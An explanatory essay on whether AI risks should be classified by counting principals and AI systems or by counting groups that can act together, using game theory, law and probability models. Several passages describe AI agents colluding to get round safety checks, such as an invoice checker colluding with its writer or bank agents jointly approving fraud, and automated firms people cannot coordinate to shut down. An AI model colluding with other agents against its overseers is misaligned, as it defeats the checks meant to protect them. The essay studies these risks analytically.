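# Counting actors or counting coordinated groups when classifying AI risk

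## Sorting AI risks by the number of people and AI systems involved

A chatbot that gives one patient bad medical advice and many trading programs that together crash a stock market call for different precautions, so researchers need a way to classify the risks of artificial intelligence (AI). One family of schemes, headcount classification, sorts them by how many people hand a task to how many AI systems. Critics think the count matters less than whether those people or systems would act together. The disagreement affects which dangers researchers study and whom regulators try to restrain.

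The main version of the scheme comes from *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, 2020), a report on how technical AI research might lower the risk of human extinction.

### Delegation and its four cells

Critch and Krueger describe the relation between people and AI systems as delegation, in which people who want something done hand responsibility for it to one or more AI systems. They chose the word so that their arguments would not depend on an AI system having a point of view of its own. Their main concern is whether the humans keep three abilities. Comprehension means understanding how a system works and what it will do. Instruction means conveying to it what it should do. Control means keeping or regaining hold of the situation when the other two fail. A system's principal, which Critch and Krueger call a "stakeholder", is the person or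 institution on whose behalf it acts.

Counting principals first and AI systems second gives four cells.

| Cell | Everyday example | Difficulty that comes with it |
|---|---|---|
| Single/single | A woman has one assistant program answer her email | Getting one system to do what one person wants |
| Single/multi | A shop owner runs separate programs for stock, deliveries and customer questions | Dividing the work, and overseeing the programs' combined effect |
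| Multi/single | The residents of a block of flats share one system that controls the heating | Serving people who disagree |
| Multi/multi | Self-driving cars with different owners meet at a junction | Systems affect one another, and no owner can see into all of them |

The cells with more people or AI systems raise problems that the single/single cell does not. A procedure that safely shuts down one AI system may be unsafe when applied to a whole fleet at once, just as a hospital can manage with one doctor out sick but not with all of them out. A committee in charge of a single system may want to discuss replacing it without the system learning of the discussion, and its members may disagree about whether the system works. In the multi/multi cell, one company may need to understand a system that belongs to another company, which has secrets to protect. Critch and Krueger expect research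 on the single/single cell to help with all of these problems but not to solve them.

### What counts as one

Any headcount needs a rule for what to count as one, and Critch and Krueger have two.

When counting people, a "single human stakeholder" is either one natural person or one institution that is "sufficiently internally aligned and organized" for an AI system to model it as a single human. The paper leaves the point at which an institution meets this standard as an open research question. A family firm whose owners agree about everything presumably qualifies, while a coalition government about to collapse presumably does not. Most institutions fall somewhere between, and the definition does not yet settle how to classify them.

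Critch and Krueger count AI systems by operational separation. They define an "AI system" very loosely, as any collection of one or more automated decision-making units, whether or not the units or their makers cooperate. For there to be *multiple* AI systems, the algorithms must run on physically or virtually separate computing units. Each unit must also have relatively high-bandwidth connections among its own sensors, processors and actuators (the parts that act on the world), and only relatively low-bandwidth connections to the other units. Bandwidth is the amount of information a channel carries in a given time. They offer this as a rough rule, with no threshold, and allow that it can sometimes be useful to view the same machinery as one composite system as well.

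The rule for counting stakeholders depends on how well people coordinate, while the rule for counting AI systems depends on the bandwidth between them, so the two can give very different totals for similar arrangements. For example, a delivery company might have 5,000 employees and run 5,000 instances of one AI model, each a running copy with its own context and task. If the company is united and well organised, its employees count as one stakeholder. If the instances exchange only short messages, they count as 5,000 systems, even when they all have the same goal.

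Applying the machine rule to people and the human rule to machines reverses the results. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) observes that spoken language has far lower bandwidth than a person's own senses and thoughts. By the machine rule, then, the employees would count as thousands of units. By the human rule, the instances might well count as one. Critics of headcounts build on the human rule, while Critch and Krueger have their own reasons for counting the machines separately. A label such as "single/multi" combines a judgement about how well some people agree with an estimate of how much data flows between some computers.

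### Why one-to-one cases multiply

Most technical work on catastrophic AI risk before 2020 dealt with the single/single cell. Critch and Krueger thought this focus could mislead because they expected single/single cases to soon involve more people or AI systems. Their multiplicity thesis holds that soon after someone develops methods for one stakeholder to delegate effectively to one powerful AI system, incentives will probably arise for other people to acquire or share control of that system, for its creators or others to replicate its capabilities, or both.

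They list four pathways. Two add systems. The creators can make money by duplicating the system and selling instances, and rival research groups that have seen what it can do have intellectual and commercial reasons to build their own. The other two add principals. Outsiders will want to own or share control of a system with so much potential impact, and the founders may disagree about how to use it. The founders may never have discussed the question, perhaps because they were not confident of succeeding or did not understand how the finished system would work. Once it exists, the stakes are higher, opinions diverge, and the team no longer acts as a single stakeholder.

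In the founders' case, the number of stakeholders goes from one to several only because the members stop agreeing, even though the team's membership hasn't changed. So at least for humans, the count has depended on coordination from the start.

Later work suggests that the number of AI systems may grow even more easily than the four pathways imply. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, note that software is easy to copy, so developers can spread the large cost of training a model over millions of instances. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes how the number can also rise without any person deciding that it should. AI agents start other agents to work on their behalf, and the agents that receive these requests tend to treat them as already approved.

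The thesis is about incentives, and it does not cover how badly things would go if it came true. In Critch and Krueger's optimistic view, people might manage a world of many powerful systems by ordinary political means, as they did with the Montreal Protocol, which banned a class of ozone-destroying chemicals in 1987, only 14 years after scientists discovered the damage. In their pessimistic view, people might fail to manage it, as in the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, a multi/multi case in which the trading algorithms of competing firms caused the trouble. Critch and Krueger do not predict which view will prove right, but they argue, as a value judgement, that it is wise to work on multi/multi problems in advance.

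### Misuse, accidents and structural harm

A more common way to sort AI risks is by how the harm comes about. For some years the usual division was between misuse and accidents. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) argued in *Thinking About Risks From AI* for adding a third perspective.

Misuse is harm from people using AI unethically, most clearly when they mean to do damage. For example, a fraudster might make a deepfake, a realistic but synthetic recording, to trick someone into giving up a password. An accident is harm from an AI system behaving in unintended ways, as when a self-driving car misreads its surroundings and crashes. Zwetsloot and Dafoe objected that both ideas focus on the last step in the chain of causes, either the person who misused the technology or the system that malfunctioned.

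Structural harm comes from incentives and interactions that no single actor controls. Zwetsloot and Dafoe illustrate this with the European railway network before the First World War. Because the timetables interlocked, governments had to decide on mobilisation quickly and all at once. On one prominent reading, which historians still debate, this helped to cause and widen the war. The trains ran as intended and nobody misused them. Zwetsloot and Dafoe also offer what amounts to a test, which is whether changing the behaviour of one agent, such as a criminal or a careless engineer, could greatly reduce the chance of harm. It could in cases of misuse or accident, but in a structural case the level of risk would stay about the same.

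One event can fit more than one of these descriptions. When an Uber self-driving car killed someone in 2018, the crash was an accident, but the pressures behind it were structural. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system, but investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for the emergency brake to prevent the crash, and that engineers had switched the brake off. The engineers feared that an over-sensitive brake would make the car look worse than its competitors, and they were under pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly considering cutting their unit.

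In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind keep misuse and structural risks but replace accidents with two categories: misalignment, where the AI system knowingly causes harm against its developer's intent, and mistakes, where it does not know that it is causing harm. They too say that the areas overlap. They define structural risks as harms from the interaction of several people, organisations or AI systems that could not have been prevented by changing one person's behaviour or one system's alignment or safety controls. They say that most failures in Critch and Krueger's multi/multi cell would be structural risks under this definition. This links the two ways of sorting, but only loosely, because a test about changing "one" person or system requires first deciding what counts as one.

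### Coordination capacity

Neither scheme directly records whether the parties can act together. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) has a separate class for risks that involve several agents, which includes both agents that collude to get round safety constraints and agents that do harm by working at cross-purposes. Critch and Krueger see the same two dangers within their single/multi cell. Machines that fail to coordinate might pollute or waste energy, while the same number of machines coordinating unexpectedly well might be able to bargain collectively with states.

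The difference is the machines' coordination capacity, which is how readily a set of actors can settle on a joint course of action and carry it out. This capacity depends on their goals, their means of communicating with or predicting one another, and their ability to keep commitments.

Goals come first because they determine whether the parties have anything to cooperate about. Cooperation is impossible when interests are purely opposed, while anything that benefits one party benefits the others when interests are purely common. Most situations lie in between. Parties with identical goals can still fail to coordinate, as Hammond and colleagues showed in a small driving experiment with GPT-3.5, an old OpenAI language model. Two copies of the model were both meant to clear the way for an emergency vehicle, but the researchers had trained one on the American convention of pulling over to the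 right and the other on an Indian convention of pulling over to the left. Together the copies failed in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training.

The Stag Hunt, one of several games that Dafoe and colleagues use, shows how communication and prediction help players coordinate. Two hunters get 1 each if both hunt stag. A hunter who hunts stag alone loses 1.2, and hunting hare brings 0 whatever the other does. If *p* is the probability that the partner hunts stag, hunting stag is worth *p* − 1.2(1 − *p*), or 2.2*p* − 1.2, which is above zero only when *p* is more than about 0.55. Two hunters who both prefer the stag may therefore both hunt hare, because neither is sure enough of the other. They can avoid this if one of them can say "stag" and be understood, or if each can predict the other well enough without communicating.

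Commitment matters when the parties are tempted to cheat. In Dafoe and colleagues' version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players get 1 each if both cooperate and 0 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 1.5 and the other loses 0.5. Each player scores higher by defecting, whether the other cooperates (1.5 rather than 1) or defects (0 rather than −0.5), so both defect and get 0. More talk would not help, since both already understand the game perfectly. But if one player can make a binding promise to cooperate if and only if the other does, the other must choose between 1 and 0, and so cooperates. Contracts, repeated dealings and a reputation worth protecting can all supply such commitments. Dafoe and colleagues also list institutions, such as norms and laws, as an aid to cooperation, which often work by strengthening understanding, communication and commitment.

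Correlated behaviour differs from coordination, although the two can look the same from outside. Suppose, to adapt an example of Critch and Krueger's, that thousands of a party's supporters see the same poll, each conclude that their candidate is safe, and stay at home, so the candidate loses. They all did the same thing for the same reason, but none of them adjusted to the others. If they had agreed on a boycott in a group chat, they would have been coordinating.

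Common origins are a strong source of correlation between AI systems. Hammond and colleagues point out that few developers can afford to build the most advanced models, so many agents are likely to run on a small number of similar ones and share their flaws, security holes and biases. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* lists this as "model monoculture". Cutting the communication links between such agents could break up a plan they had made together, but it would not prevent a mistake that each of them makes independently.

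### Three positions

The disagreement over headcounts is among three proposals for sorting AI risks. The first counts separate entities, so the type of a risk depends on how many principals and how many operationally separate AI systems take part. The second counts coordination blocs, which are sets of people, AI systems or both that can be expected to act together on a given matter. The third, from Hammond and colleagues, classifies risks by the agents' goals and by whether cooperation among them is desirable. It distinguishes miscoordination (agents with the same goal fail to cooperate), conflict (agents with different goals fail to cooperate) and collusion (agents cooperate where the people affected or responsible do not want them to).

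Suppose two rival petrol stations each let a program set their prices, and both programs end up keeping prices high. By headcount this is a multi/multi case, whether or not the programs respond to each other. Someone who counts blocs would want to know whether they do, or whether they only respond to the same wholesale price. If the programs respond to each other, that person would treat them as a single seller facing the motorists. Hammond and colleagues would call this collusion, because people want sellers in a market to compete.

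## The case for classifying groups that act together

The proposal to count coordination blocs instead of separate people and systems rests on a short argument:

1. Two situations with the same number of principals and the same number of AI systems can carry very different risks.
2. If the actors' abilities and opportunities are also the same, the difference lies in whether they act together.
3. A classification of risks should follow whatever makes the difference to the risk.
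4. Therefore, a classification of risks should sort by coordination blocs and not by separate people and systems.

Suppose a company has one AI agent that writes invoices and another that checks them. If the checker does its job, a false invoice has to get past both agents, but if the two collude, the check offers no protection. Counting actors doesn't distinguish these cases, because both involve one company delegating to two systems. The agents' skills and access to the accounts may also be the same in both cases, so these factors don't explain the difference in risk.

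The condition about abilities and opportunities accounts for other ways in which cases with equal counts can differ. Two agents with access to a power station are more dangerous than two with access to a recipe collection, however well either pair cooperates.

Critch and Russell (2023) defend something close to the third premise in *TASRA*, a taxonomy of the harms that AI could do to whole societies. They hold that a taxonomy is useful only to the extent that it reveals new risks or recommends helpful interventions. Sorting harms by whether they happen on a prime-numbered day of the month, for example, would cover every case but do neither. By this standard, joint action belongs in the classification because it calls for a different intervention. A company can give a checker that simply misses errors better training, but if the checker is colluding with the writer, the company has to separate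 them or replace one.

The premises show that a classification should take account of joint action, but it could do that and still count individual actors, so the conclusion goes a little further than the premises support.

### Institutions that count as one

Critch and Krueger already accept part of this argument, since they count a united, well-organised institution as one stakeholder. Counting a ministry this way works only if it is united, though a defender of headcounts might call it just a shortcut to avoid listing every employee. Officials in a divided ministry may give an AI system contradictory instructions, and then the system's designers need to know about the factions.

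Critch gave unity a larger role in his later taxonomy with Russell. Its first question is whether a unified group, such as a company, an army or a social movement, is primarily accountable for creating the technology. If not, the harm belongs under "diffusion of responsibility". If so, questions about what the creators expected and intended divide the harms into five more types. The question about unity comes first because the questions about intention depend on the answer. When several systems with different objectives are involved, there may be no well-defined "creator's intent" to ask about.

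This taxonomy classifies risks by whether the creators are united, not whether the AI systems are. One of its stories shows why it also matters whether bystanders can coordinate. Without anyone planning it, fully automated companies trade more and more with one another until they no longer need customers or staff, and they begin to use up farmland and drinking water. By the time people are certain of the danger, they depend on the companies for basic needs and struggle to agree on when and how to shut them down. The people far outnumber the companies, but that does not help them if they cannot act together.

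Judges in American competition cases face a similar problem, because the law on agreements between separate businesses does not apply to decisions within a single one. The teams of the National Football League managed their own intellectual property until 1963, when they formed a joint company to develop and license it. In *American Needle, Inc. v. National Football League* (2010), the US Supreme Court had to decide whether the teams counted as one business or many. It held that the answer depended on whether the agreement joined "independent centers of decisionmaking", and that legal form did not settle this. The Court found that the teams' agreement did join such centers.

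The same test can also lower the count. *American Needle Ten Years Later* (Lindsay, 2019) points out that courts in earlier cases had treated several legally distinct entities as a single decision-maker. In both kinds of case, the judges asked about a particular agreement. Likewise, a coordination bloc is a bloc only on a given matter. Two firms that lobby together for a tax cut may still compete for every customer.

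### Defining one actor by what it can do

The philosopher Nick Bostrom applied this way of thinking to the whole world in *What is a Singleton?* (2005), where he defined a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The agency must be able to prevent any internal or external threat to its existence and supremacy, and it must have effective control over major features of its domain, such as taxes and territory.

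The definition does not specify how many members the agency has. A singleton could be a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic, or a machine so intelligent that nobody could thwart its plans. It could also exist without a government, for example if all advanced cultures came to hold the same values, or if a moral code spread because its followers favoured one another, giving everyone else a selfish reason to join. A singleton can contain a huge variety of agents with different goals, as a liberal democracy does. According to Bostrom, all singletons share the ability to solve global coordination problems. A government of the whole Earth would not qualify if there were independent space colonies within reach.

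Bostrom thinks a singleton could end arms races and prevent a wasteful scramble for resources in space, but that if it went bad, a whole civilisation would go bad with it. A badly run country among many has some protection, because its people can emigrate, new technology can arrive from abroad, and better-run neighbours can overtake it or serve as a model for reform. So knowing that a set of actors has become a bloc is not enough to tell whether the risk has gone up or down.

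Two commenters on the Effective Altruism Forum, Brian and Daniel, reached a simpler rule in 2021 in the comments on *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*, a conversation with a well-known writer on the dangers of AI. They wanted to know when a world with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the intellectual work that people can, would be "unipolar", with one centre of power, and when it would be "multipolar", with several.

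Brian first proposed calling a world multipolar if its agents had different values, but admitted that this depends on the level of description. People usually think of the United States as one actor, although 330 million people live there. Daniel replied that the distinction matters because people worry about conflict and failures of cooperation, and suggested defining it by whether conflict is a significant possibility. Brian agreed that people are more inclined to speak of many entities in such cases.

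The conflict rule fits the label to the worry behind it, but an example from the same discussion shows that it needs a qualification. The Spanish conquistadors fought one another during their conquests, but with native allies who outnumbered them a hundred to one, they subdued populations at least a thousand times their own size. In Mexico, some people called for all the natives to unite against the invaders, but they were a minority. The rule would count the Spaniards as many actors, although their divisions did not protect the people they conquered. The rule works better if it considers only conflict over the issue that matters for the risk, since the Spaniards disagreed about who should command but not about whether to conquer. Brian thought the case was special because one side was far ahead in technology. If so, the example does not separate the effect of unity from the effect of technology.

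Common goals are not enough to make a bloc, as another example in the thread illustrates. Everyone who works for a dictator may want the dictator gone, but nobody dares to move first, because the others might report the plotter to save themselves. These officials have no safe way to communicate and no way to hold one another to a promise.

### Agreement as a crime

American law makes it a crime to agree to commit a crime. The main federal conspiracy statute, which Open Casebook's *Conspiracy* reprints, applies when two or more people conspire to commit an offence against the United States and at least one of them does something to bring it about. Each member faces a maximum of five years in prison, whether the group has two members or fifty.

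The reasoning behind such laws appears in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Callanan v. United States* (1961). A jury had convicted Callanan both of obstructing commerce by extortion and of conspiring to do so. He received twelve years on each count, one after the other, although the judge replaced the second term with probation. Callanan argued that Congress had not meant to punish him twice. The Court disagreed. Justice Felix Frankfurter wrote that "partnership in crime" is a greater potential threat to the public than individual offences, for four reasons:

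- Criminals who act in concert are more likely to succeed.
- They are less likely to back out.
- They can often achieve more complex ends than one criminal could.
- Once they have combined, they are more likely to commit other crimes, unrelated to the original plan.

Courts have sometimes allowed a heavier punishment for agreeing to commit a crime than for committing it. Justice Frankfurter cited an earlier case in which the Supreme Court upheld a two-year prison sentence for conspiring to commit a crime that itself carried only a $100 fine.

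Judges deciding how many conspiracies exist also look beyond the number of agreements. In *Blumenthal v. United States* (1947), a price-control case, the defendants had made more than one agreement, but the U.S. Supreme Court found a single overall conspiracy because each agreement was an essential step in it.

The parallel gives the bloc argument some support, but Frankfurter's four reasons are generalisations about criminals, not measurements. The conspiracy doctrine is also disputed. *The Crime of Conspiracy Thrives* (Marcus, 2015) describes most of a century of controversy about it in the Supreme Court. In 1973 the law professor Philip Johnson called for its abolition, while Katyal defends it using psychological and economic research on how people behave in groups. The courts also kept counting individual crimes when they began to count agreements. Callanan was guilty of extortion as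 well as conspiracy, which suggests a classification that records both individual actors and groups.

### Ten agents and two kinds of harm

A simple probability model shows how much joint action can matter. Suppose a bank runs ten AI agents, each with a 0.1 probability of being inclined to do something harmful on a given day. A very large fraudulent transfer requires approval from six agents, but any one agent can leak the customer list.

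First suppose the agents are independent, so knowing one agent's inclination doesn't help predict another's. There are 210 ways to choose six agents out of ten. For each choice, the probability that exactly those six are inclined to approve the transfer is 0.1⁶ × 0.9⁴, or about 0.00000066. Multiplying by 210 gives about 0.00014. Adding the much smaller probabilities for seven, eight, nine and ten agents brings the total to about 0.00015, or one day in 6,800.

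Now suppose the agents are perfectly aligned with one another, so that either all of them are inclined to take part in a fraudulent transfer or none are. The probability of the transfer is then 0.1, or one day in ten. Each agent is as trustworthy as before, and an average of one agent per day is still badly inclined, but the transfer is about 680 times more likely.

Alignment between agents has the opposite effect on a harm that any single agent can do, such as a leak, because each independent agent adds a separate chance for something to go wrong. If ten independent agents each behave well with probability 0.9, they all behave well with probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35, so the probability of a leak is about 0.65. If they are perfectly aligned with one another, it is only 0.1.

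The results are less obvious for two blocs of five, where members of each bloc always agree but the blocs are independent of each other.

| Agents needed for the harm | Ten independent agents | Two blocs of five | One bloc of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.65 | 0.19 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.26 | 0.19 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 0.07 | 0.19 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 0.0016 | 0.19 | 0.10 |
| 6 | 0.00015 | 0.01 | 0.10 |

Independent agents are more dangerous than a single bloc when a harm needs only one or two agents, and less dangerous when it needs three or more. Even then, two smaller blocs can be more dangerous than one large one. If the harm needs five agents, two blocs of five are almost twice as dangerous as one bloc of ten, because either can do it alone. If it needs six, the two blocs are a tenth as dangerous as the single bloc, because both must go wrong on the same day.

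A bloc of five is harmless on its own if the bank requires six approvals. Anyone who classifies by blocs therefore needs to know how many members each bloc has and how many agents it takes to cause the harm.

Even a little correlation can matter. Suppose the agents are independent on 99 per cent of days but perfectly correlated on the rest, perhaps because a faulty update sometimes reaches all of them. The probability of the fraudulent transfer rises nearly eightfold, from 0.00015 to about 0.0011, while the probability of a leak hardly changes. A bank that relies on six approvals would therefore be wise to look for rare faults that all ten agents share.

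Human criminals face similar thresholds. *Sentencing Co-Offenders* (2022) describes two burglars who can rob a bank only together, while either can rob a small shop alone. The bank holds $2,000 and each shop $1,000, so each burglar gains $1,000 either way. If courts sentence each burglar for the whole sum stolen, robbing the bank carries the heavier penalty, so the burglars will choose the shops. Precautions against joint action can therefore shift harm to acts that need only one person.

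The model accounts for correlation between agents but not communication. It gives the same probability of 0.1 whether the ten agents have made a plan or merely share a fault. It also assumes that a bloc is as likely to go wrong as one of its members, and talking could change that. If the agents voted and acted only when six or more were in favour, the probability would be 0.00015 for both the leak and the transfer. If any one of them could persuade all the others to act, the probability would be 0.65 for both. Frankfurter's claim that partners in crime are less likely to back out amounts to saying that groups make their members more inclined to do harm, but a group of cautious colleagues might make them less so.

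### Whether the argument is circular

A critic might object that blocs can be identified only in hindsight. If a bloc is defined as a set of actors who act together, the claim that blocs act together is true by definition. An investigator could say after any disaster that the actors involved were a bloc, and after any quiet year that they were not, so the label would describe the outcome without explaining it.

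Proponents reply that membership depends on what one can expect beforehand. A chemist can say that sugar is soluble without dropping it into water, because solubility depends on sugar's structure. Similarly, an investigator can judge the coordination capacity of ten agents before they act. A forecast based on that judgement can be wrong, since ten agents with a common goal and an open channel might still fail to agree on a plan.

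This works only if investigators can find out about goals, channels and commitments before the harm occurs, which is a separate practical problem. The reply also works better for some versions of the idea than for others. Bostrom defines a singleton partly by its ability to solve global coordination problems, so a singleton could solve them by definition. That paper's substantive claims are about how a singleton might arise and whether it would be good. Daniel's rule has a similar weakness. If "multipolar" simply means that conflict is a significant possibility, multipolarity cannot also be the reason to expect conflict.

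### Conflict inside a single person

Another objection starts from Brian's remark that even one person has conflicting emotions and intuitions. If a divided ministry counts as several actors, then perhaps a smoker who wants to quit counts as two. Counting blocs would have no natural stopping point, unlike counting people, which stops at the individual.

One answer is that the parts of a person cannot act separately. The smoker may be torn about the next cigarette but can only light it or not, whereas the ministry's factions can hire different lawyers, brief different newspapers and sign different contracts. On this view a person is an unusually dependable bloc, and an analyst can treat the person as one actor without denying the inner conflict. In the bank example, the calculation would be the same however much inner conflict lay behind an agent's probability of 0.1.

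*AGIs as collectives* makes a similar distinction for AI systems, between the modules of a single AGI and the members of a collective AGI. Developers train the modules together on one objective, but they train the members as individuals, and cooperation between them emerges during training or afterwards. This is a reason to expect less conflict among modules than among members, but it is not conclusive, because members trained separately may come to cooperate very reliably.

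Inner conflict still matters when other people can influence it. A burglar with doubts might go home if alone but stay if a partner is waiting. Frankfurter was worried partly about this effect. To predict the burglary, an analyst has to consider the doubts and the partner together.

This doesn't settle how far to divide a group. A sensible rule is to stop when another split would no longer change the forecast, but people can disagree about when that is. "Significant possibility" has no defined threshold, and neither does "low bandwidth" in Critch and Krueger's rule for counting machines. One analyst might count a ministry whose officials quarrel but usually follow orders as a single bloc, while another might count it as three.

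## The case for counting separate people and systems

Analysts who disagree about whether a ministry is one bloc or three can still agree that it employs 400 officials. This supports classifying risks by headcount because the number of actors also affects the danger. More actors mean more chances that somebody will make a bad decision, more parties who might break a deal, more people who might refuse an order, and more people to carry out a plan. How much each effect matters independently of coordination varies by case.

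### Separate units with one goal

Critch and Krueger advise against treating operationally separate machines as a single agent, even when they work together. They concede that doing so is tempting because it leaves fewer concepts to handle, but they argue that it hides two problems. The designers have to decide how much freedom to give each machine without disrupting the group's work, and how to divide responsibilities among the machines.

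Suppose a mountain rescue service sends two identical drones to find a hiker, who is equally likely to be in the northern or the southern valley. Each drone has enough battery to search one valley, and the mountains block radio contact. A single agent with two bodies would search both valleys and find the hiker. But two copies of the same program, with the same information and no assigned roles, may well make the same choice. If they always do, they find the hiker only 50% of the time. If each picks a valley at random, they choose different valleys half the time, which raises their chance of success to 75%. To guarantee finding the hiker, somebody has to assign one to each valley before the drones leave.

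The drones share a goal and have no reason to deceive each other, so the difficulty comes entirely from there being two of them. Computer scientists model such problems as decentralised partially observable Markov decision processes (Dec-POMDPs), in which several units each see part of the situation and choose their own actions, but all receive the same reward. Critch and Krueger recommend this model for studying machines that serve a common purpose.

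Critch and Krueger also expect more machines to work this way. Individual processors are reaching physical speed limits, so designers increasingly get more computing power by running many processors in parallel. Physics also limits how much data these processors can exchange. They conclude that large computer systems will almost certainly consist of operationally separate parts at some scale.

Having several people in charge can cause similar trouble. A method that safely returns control from a self-driving car to its driver might not work for an automated air traffic control system, where several human controllers would have to take over at once and agree on who was directing which aircraft.

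Someone who prefers to count blocs can accept all of this. They would say the two drones are a bloc with a problem in its internal organisation, and that a good description of a bloc includes its members and the links between them. The Dec-POMDP combines the two views, since it has several units but only one reward. Which view is more useful depends on the concern. A manager who wants a fleet of machines to do its job properly needs to know how many units there are and what each can see, while a government that fears the fleet might turn against it mainly needs to know whether the units would do so together.

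### When one actor is enough

The number of actors matters more directly when any one of them can cause the harm. The example of the ten agents at the bank showed this for agents inclined to misbehave. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, showed that the number also matters when every actor means well.

In one of their examples, twenty nations can each cool the planet by spraying sulphate particles into the air. Each nation considers whether this would be good for the world. Nineteen decide that it would not, but one decides that it would, goes ahead, and cools the planet.

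Suppose the plan would do harm, with a true value of −1. Each agent's estimate is the true value plus a random error, which follows a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. An agent acts if its estimate is above 0, so it acts wrongly if its error is greater than 1. The probability of this, *p*, is about 0.16. If *N* agents decide independently, the probability that at least one acts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

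| Agents able to act | Probability that at least one goes ahead |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.16 |
| 2 | 0.29 |
| 4 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.82 |
| 20 | 0.97 |

Each of these agents is unbiased, as likely to underestimate the value as to overestimate it, but the most optimistic one decides for everyone. As the group grows, the highest estimate tends to get further from the true value, even though the average tends to get closer. Economists call a similar effect in auctions the winner's curse, because the bidder who overestimates an item most buys it and therefore often pays too much.

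Bostrom and colleagues cite the introduction of wild rabbits to Australia as a real case. In the mid-nineteenth century, many people could have imported them. In 1859 the landowner Thomas Austin brought in a dozen or two from England, reportedly saying that a few rabbits could do little harm. Their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

More actors can make some outcomes better. If the plan's true value were +1, a single agent would go ahead with probability 0.84, while at least one of five agents would almost certainly do so. Bostrom and colleagues acknowledge that mavericks have often done good. They discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers, secret documents about the Vietnam War, even though most colleagues with access presumably thought leaking them was wrong.

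The curse also works in reverse when everyone has to agree. If five agents must all approve a plan whose true value is +1, the probability that at least one blocks it is 0.58. Each of the five permanent members of the United Nations Security Council can veto a resolution. Some vetoes protect national interests, but others may reflect an honest mistake about the common good.

One reply is that the unilateralist's curse depends on the agents deciding separately. If five agents considering the same harmful plan agree on a way to decide, the probability of a mistake falls sharply.

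| How the five agents decide | Probability that the harmful plan goes ahead |
|---|---|
| Each acts on its own estimate | 0.58 |
| One agent, chosen in advance, decides for all | 0.16 |
| They hold a majority vote | 0.03 |
| They act on the average of their estimates | 0.01 |

Five agents who vote are safer than one agent who decides alone, because the group benefits from having five opinions. Coordination therefore does more than cancel the effect of having more agents. American microbiologists did something similar in 1974, when they agreed to pause research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources. They resumed under shared guidelines after a conference at Asilomar in February 1975.

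Agents may not even need to communicate. A careful agent can reason that its decision matters only if everyone else has decided against the plan, and that it should therefore distrust its own optimism. Bostrom and colleagues calculate that, if the true values of plans follow a normal distribution around 0, two agents do best to act only on estimates above 0.54, and four agents only on estimates above 1. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, a LessWrong post, likewise argues that it is a mistake to see the unilateralist's curse as a flaw in agents as such.

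A defender of headcounts can answer that the right threshold for acting depends on the number of agents. An agent who doesn't know whether one other person or twenty could take the same step can't tell how cautious to be, so correcting for the unilateralist's curse usually requires at least a rough headcount.

An agreement may also fail to bind everyone who takes part in it. Bostrom and colleagues imagine five nations that vote on a project to change the climate. Four will respect the result, but the fifth intends to go ahead whatever the others decide. An analyst who counted the five as one bloc because they had all voted would badly underestimate the danger. Consultation can be dangerous too, because scientists who ask widely whether to publish a hazardous discovery spread it by asking. When one actor is enough to cause harm, the risk depends on how many parties will make their own decision,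 and wrongly including even one of them in a bloc makes that count wrong.

### How many can keep a deal

In the cases discussed so far, more actors meant more danger or more difficulty. But more actors can reduce the danger of collusion, because a larger group finds it harder to keep an agreement.

The standard demonstration comes from the economics of price fixing. *The Economics of Tacit Collusion* (Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues, 2003) sets it out for the European Commission, which has to judge whether a merger would make collusion easier. Firms collude tacitly when they keep prices high without a spoken agreement, because each expects a price cut to start a price war.

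Suppose *n* petrol stations sell the same petrol and have the same costs. If they all charge the agreed high price, they make a total profit of *π* per period, or *π*/*n* each. A station that charges slightly less takes all the customers and almost all of *π*. It can do this only once, because the others then cut their prices to cost and nobody makes a profit again.

Whether cheating pays depends on how much a station cares about the future. The discount factor, *δ*, measures this: a pound in the next period is worth *δ* pounds now. Keeping to the high price for ever is therefore worth

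*π*/*n* × (1 + *δ* + *δ*² + …) = *π* / (*n*(1 − *δ*)).

Cheating is worth *π*. A station keeps to the high price if *π* / (*n*(1 − *δ*)) is at least *π*, which is the same as

*δ* ≥ 1 − 1/*n*.

Two stations therefore need a discount factor of at least 0.5, three need about 0.67, and eight need 0.875. If the discount factor is 0.6, two stations can keep the price at the monopoly level, but three cannot. Each extra station reduces every station's share of the profit, so each gains less by keeping to the agreed price and can take more customers by undercutting it.

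The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that large groups often fail to pursue interests that all their members share, unless something like compulsion or a private reward gets individuals to contribute. Suppose a lobbying campaign would cost £10,000 and bring an industry £100,000, divided equally among its firms. With five firms, each would gain £20,000, so any of them could profitably pay for the whole campaign. With fifty, each would gain only £2,000, so every firm would prefer to let somebody else pay.

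In both arguments, the number of actors is one of the causes of coordination. Someone who classifies by blocs could therefore use a headcount as evidence about whether a bloc will form. The price-fixing formula itself gives some reason to doubt how good this evidence is.

If *δ* reflects only the interest rate, *n* firms can collude as long as the rate per period is at most 1/(*n* − 1), which is 100 per cent for two firms and about 14 per cent for eight. A period is the time competitors take to respond to a price cut. If they respond within a week and the interest rate is 10 per cent a year, the weekly rate is about 0.2 per cent, and about 500 firms could collude under the formula. In practice, rivals may be slow to notice a price cut, and new firms may enter the market. Even so, the number of actors that can collude depends heavily on how fast they can detect and respond to each other's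 actions.

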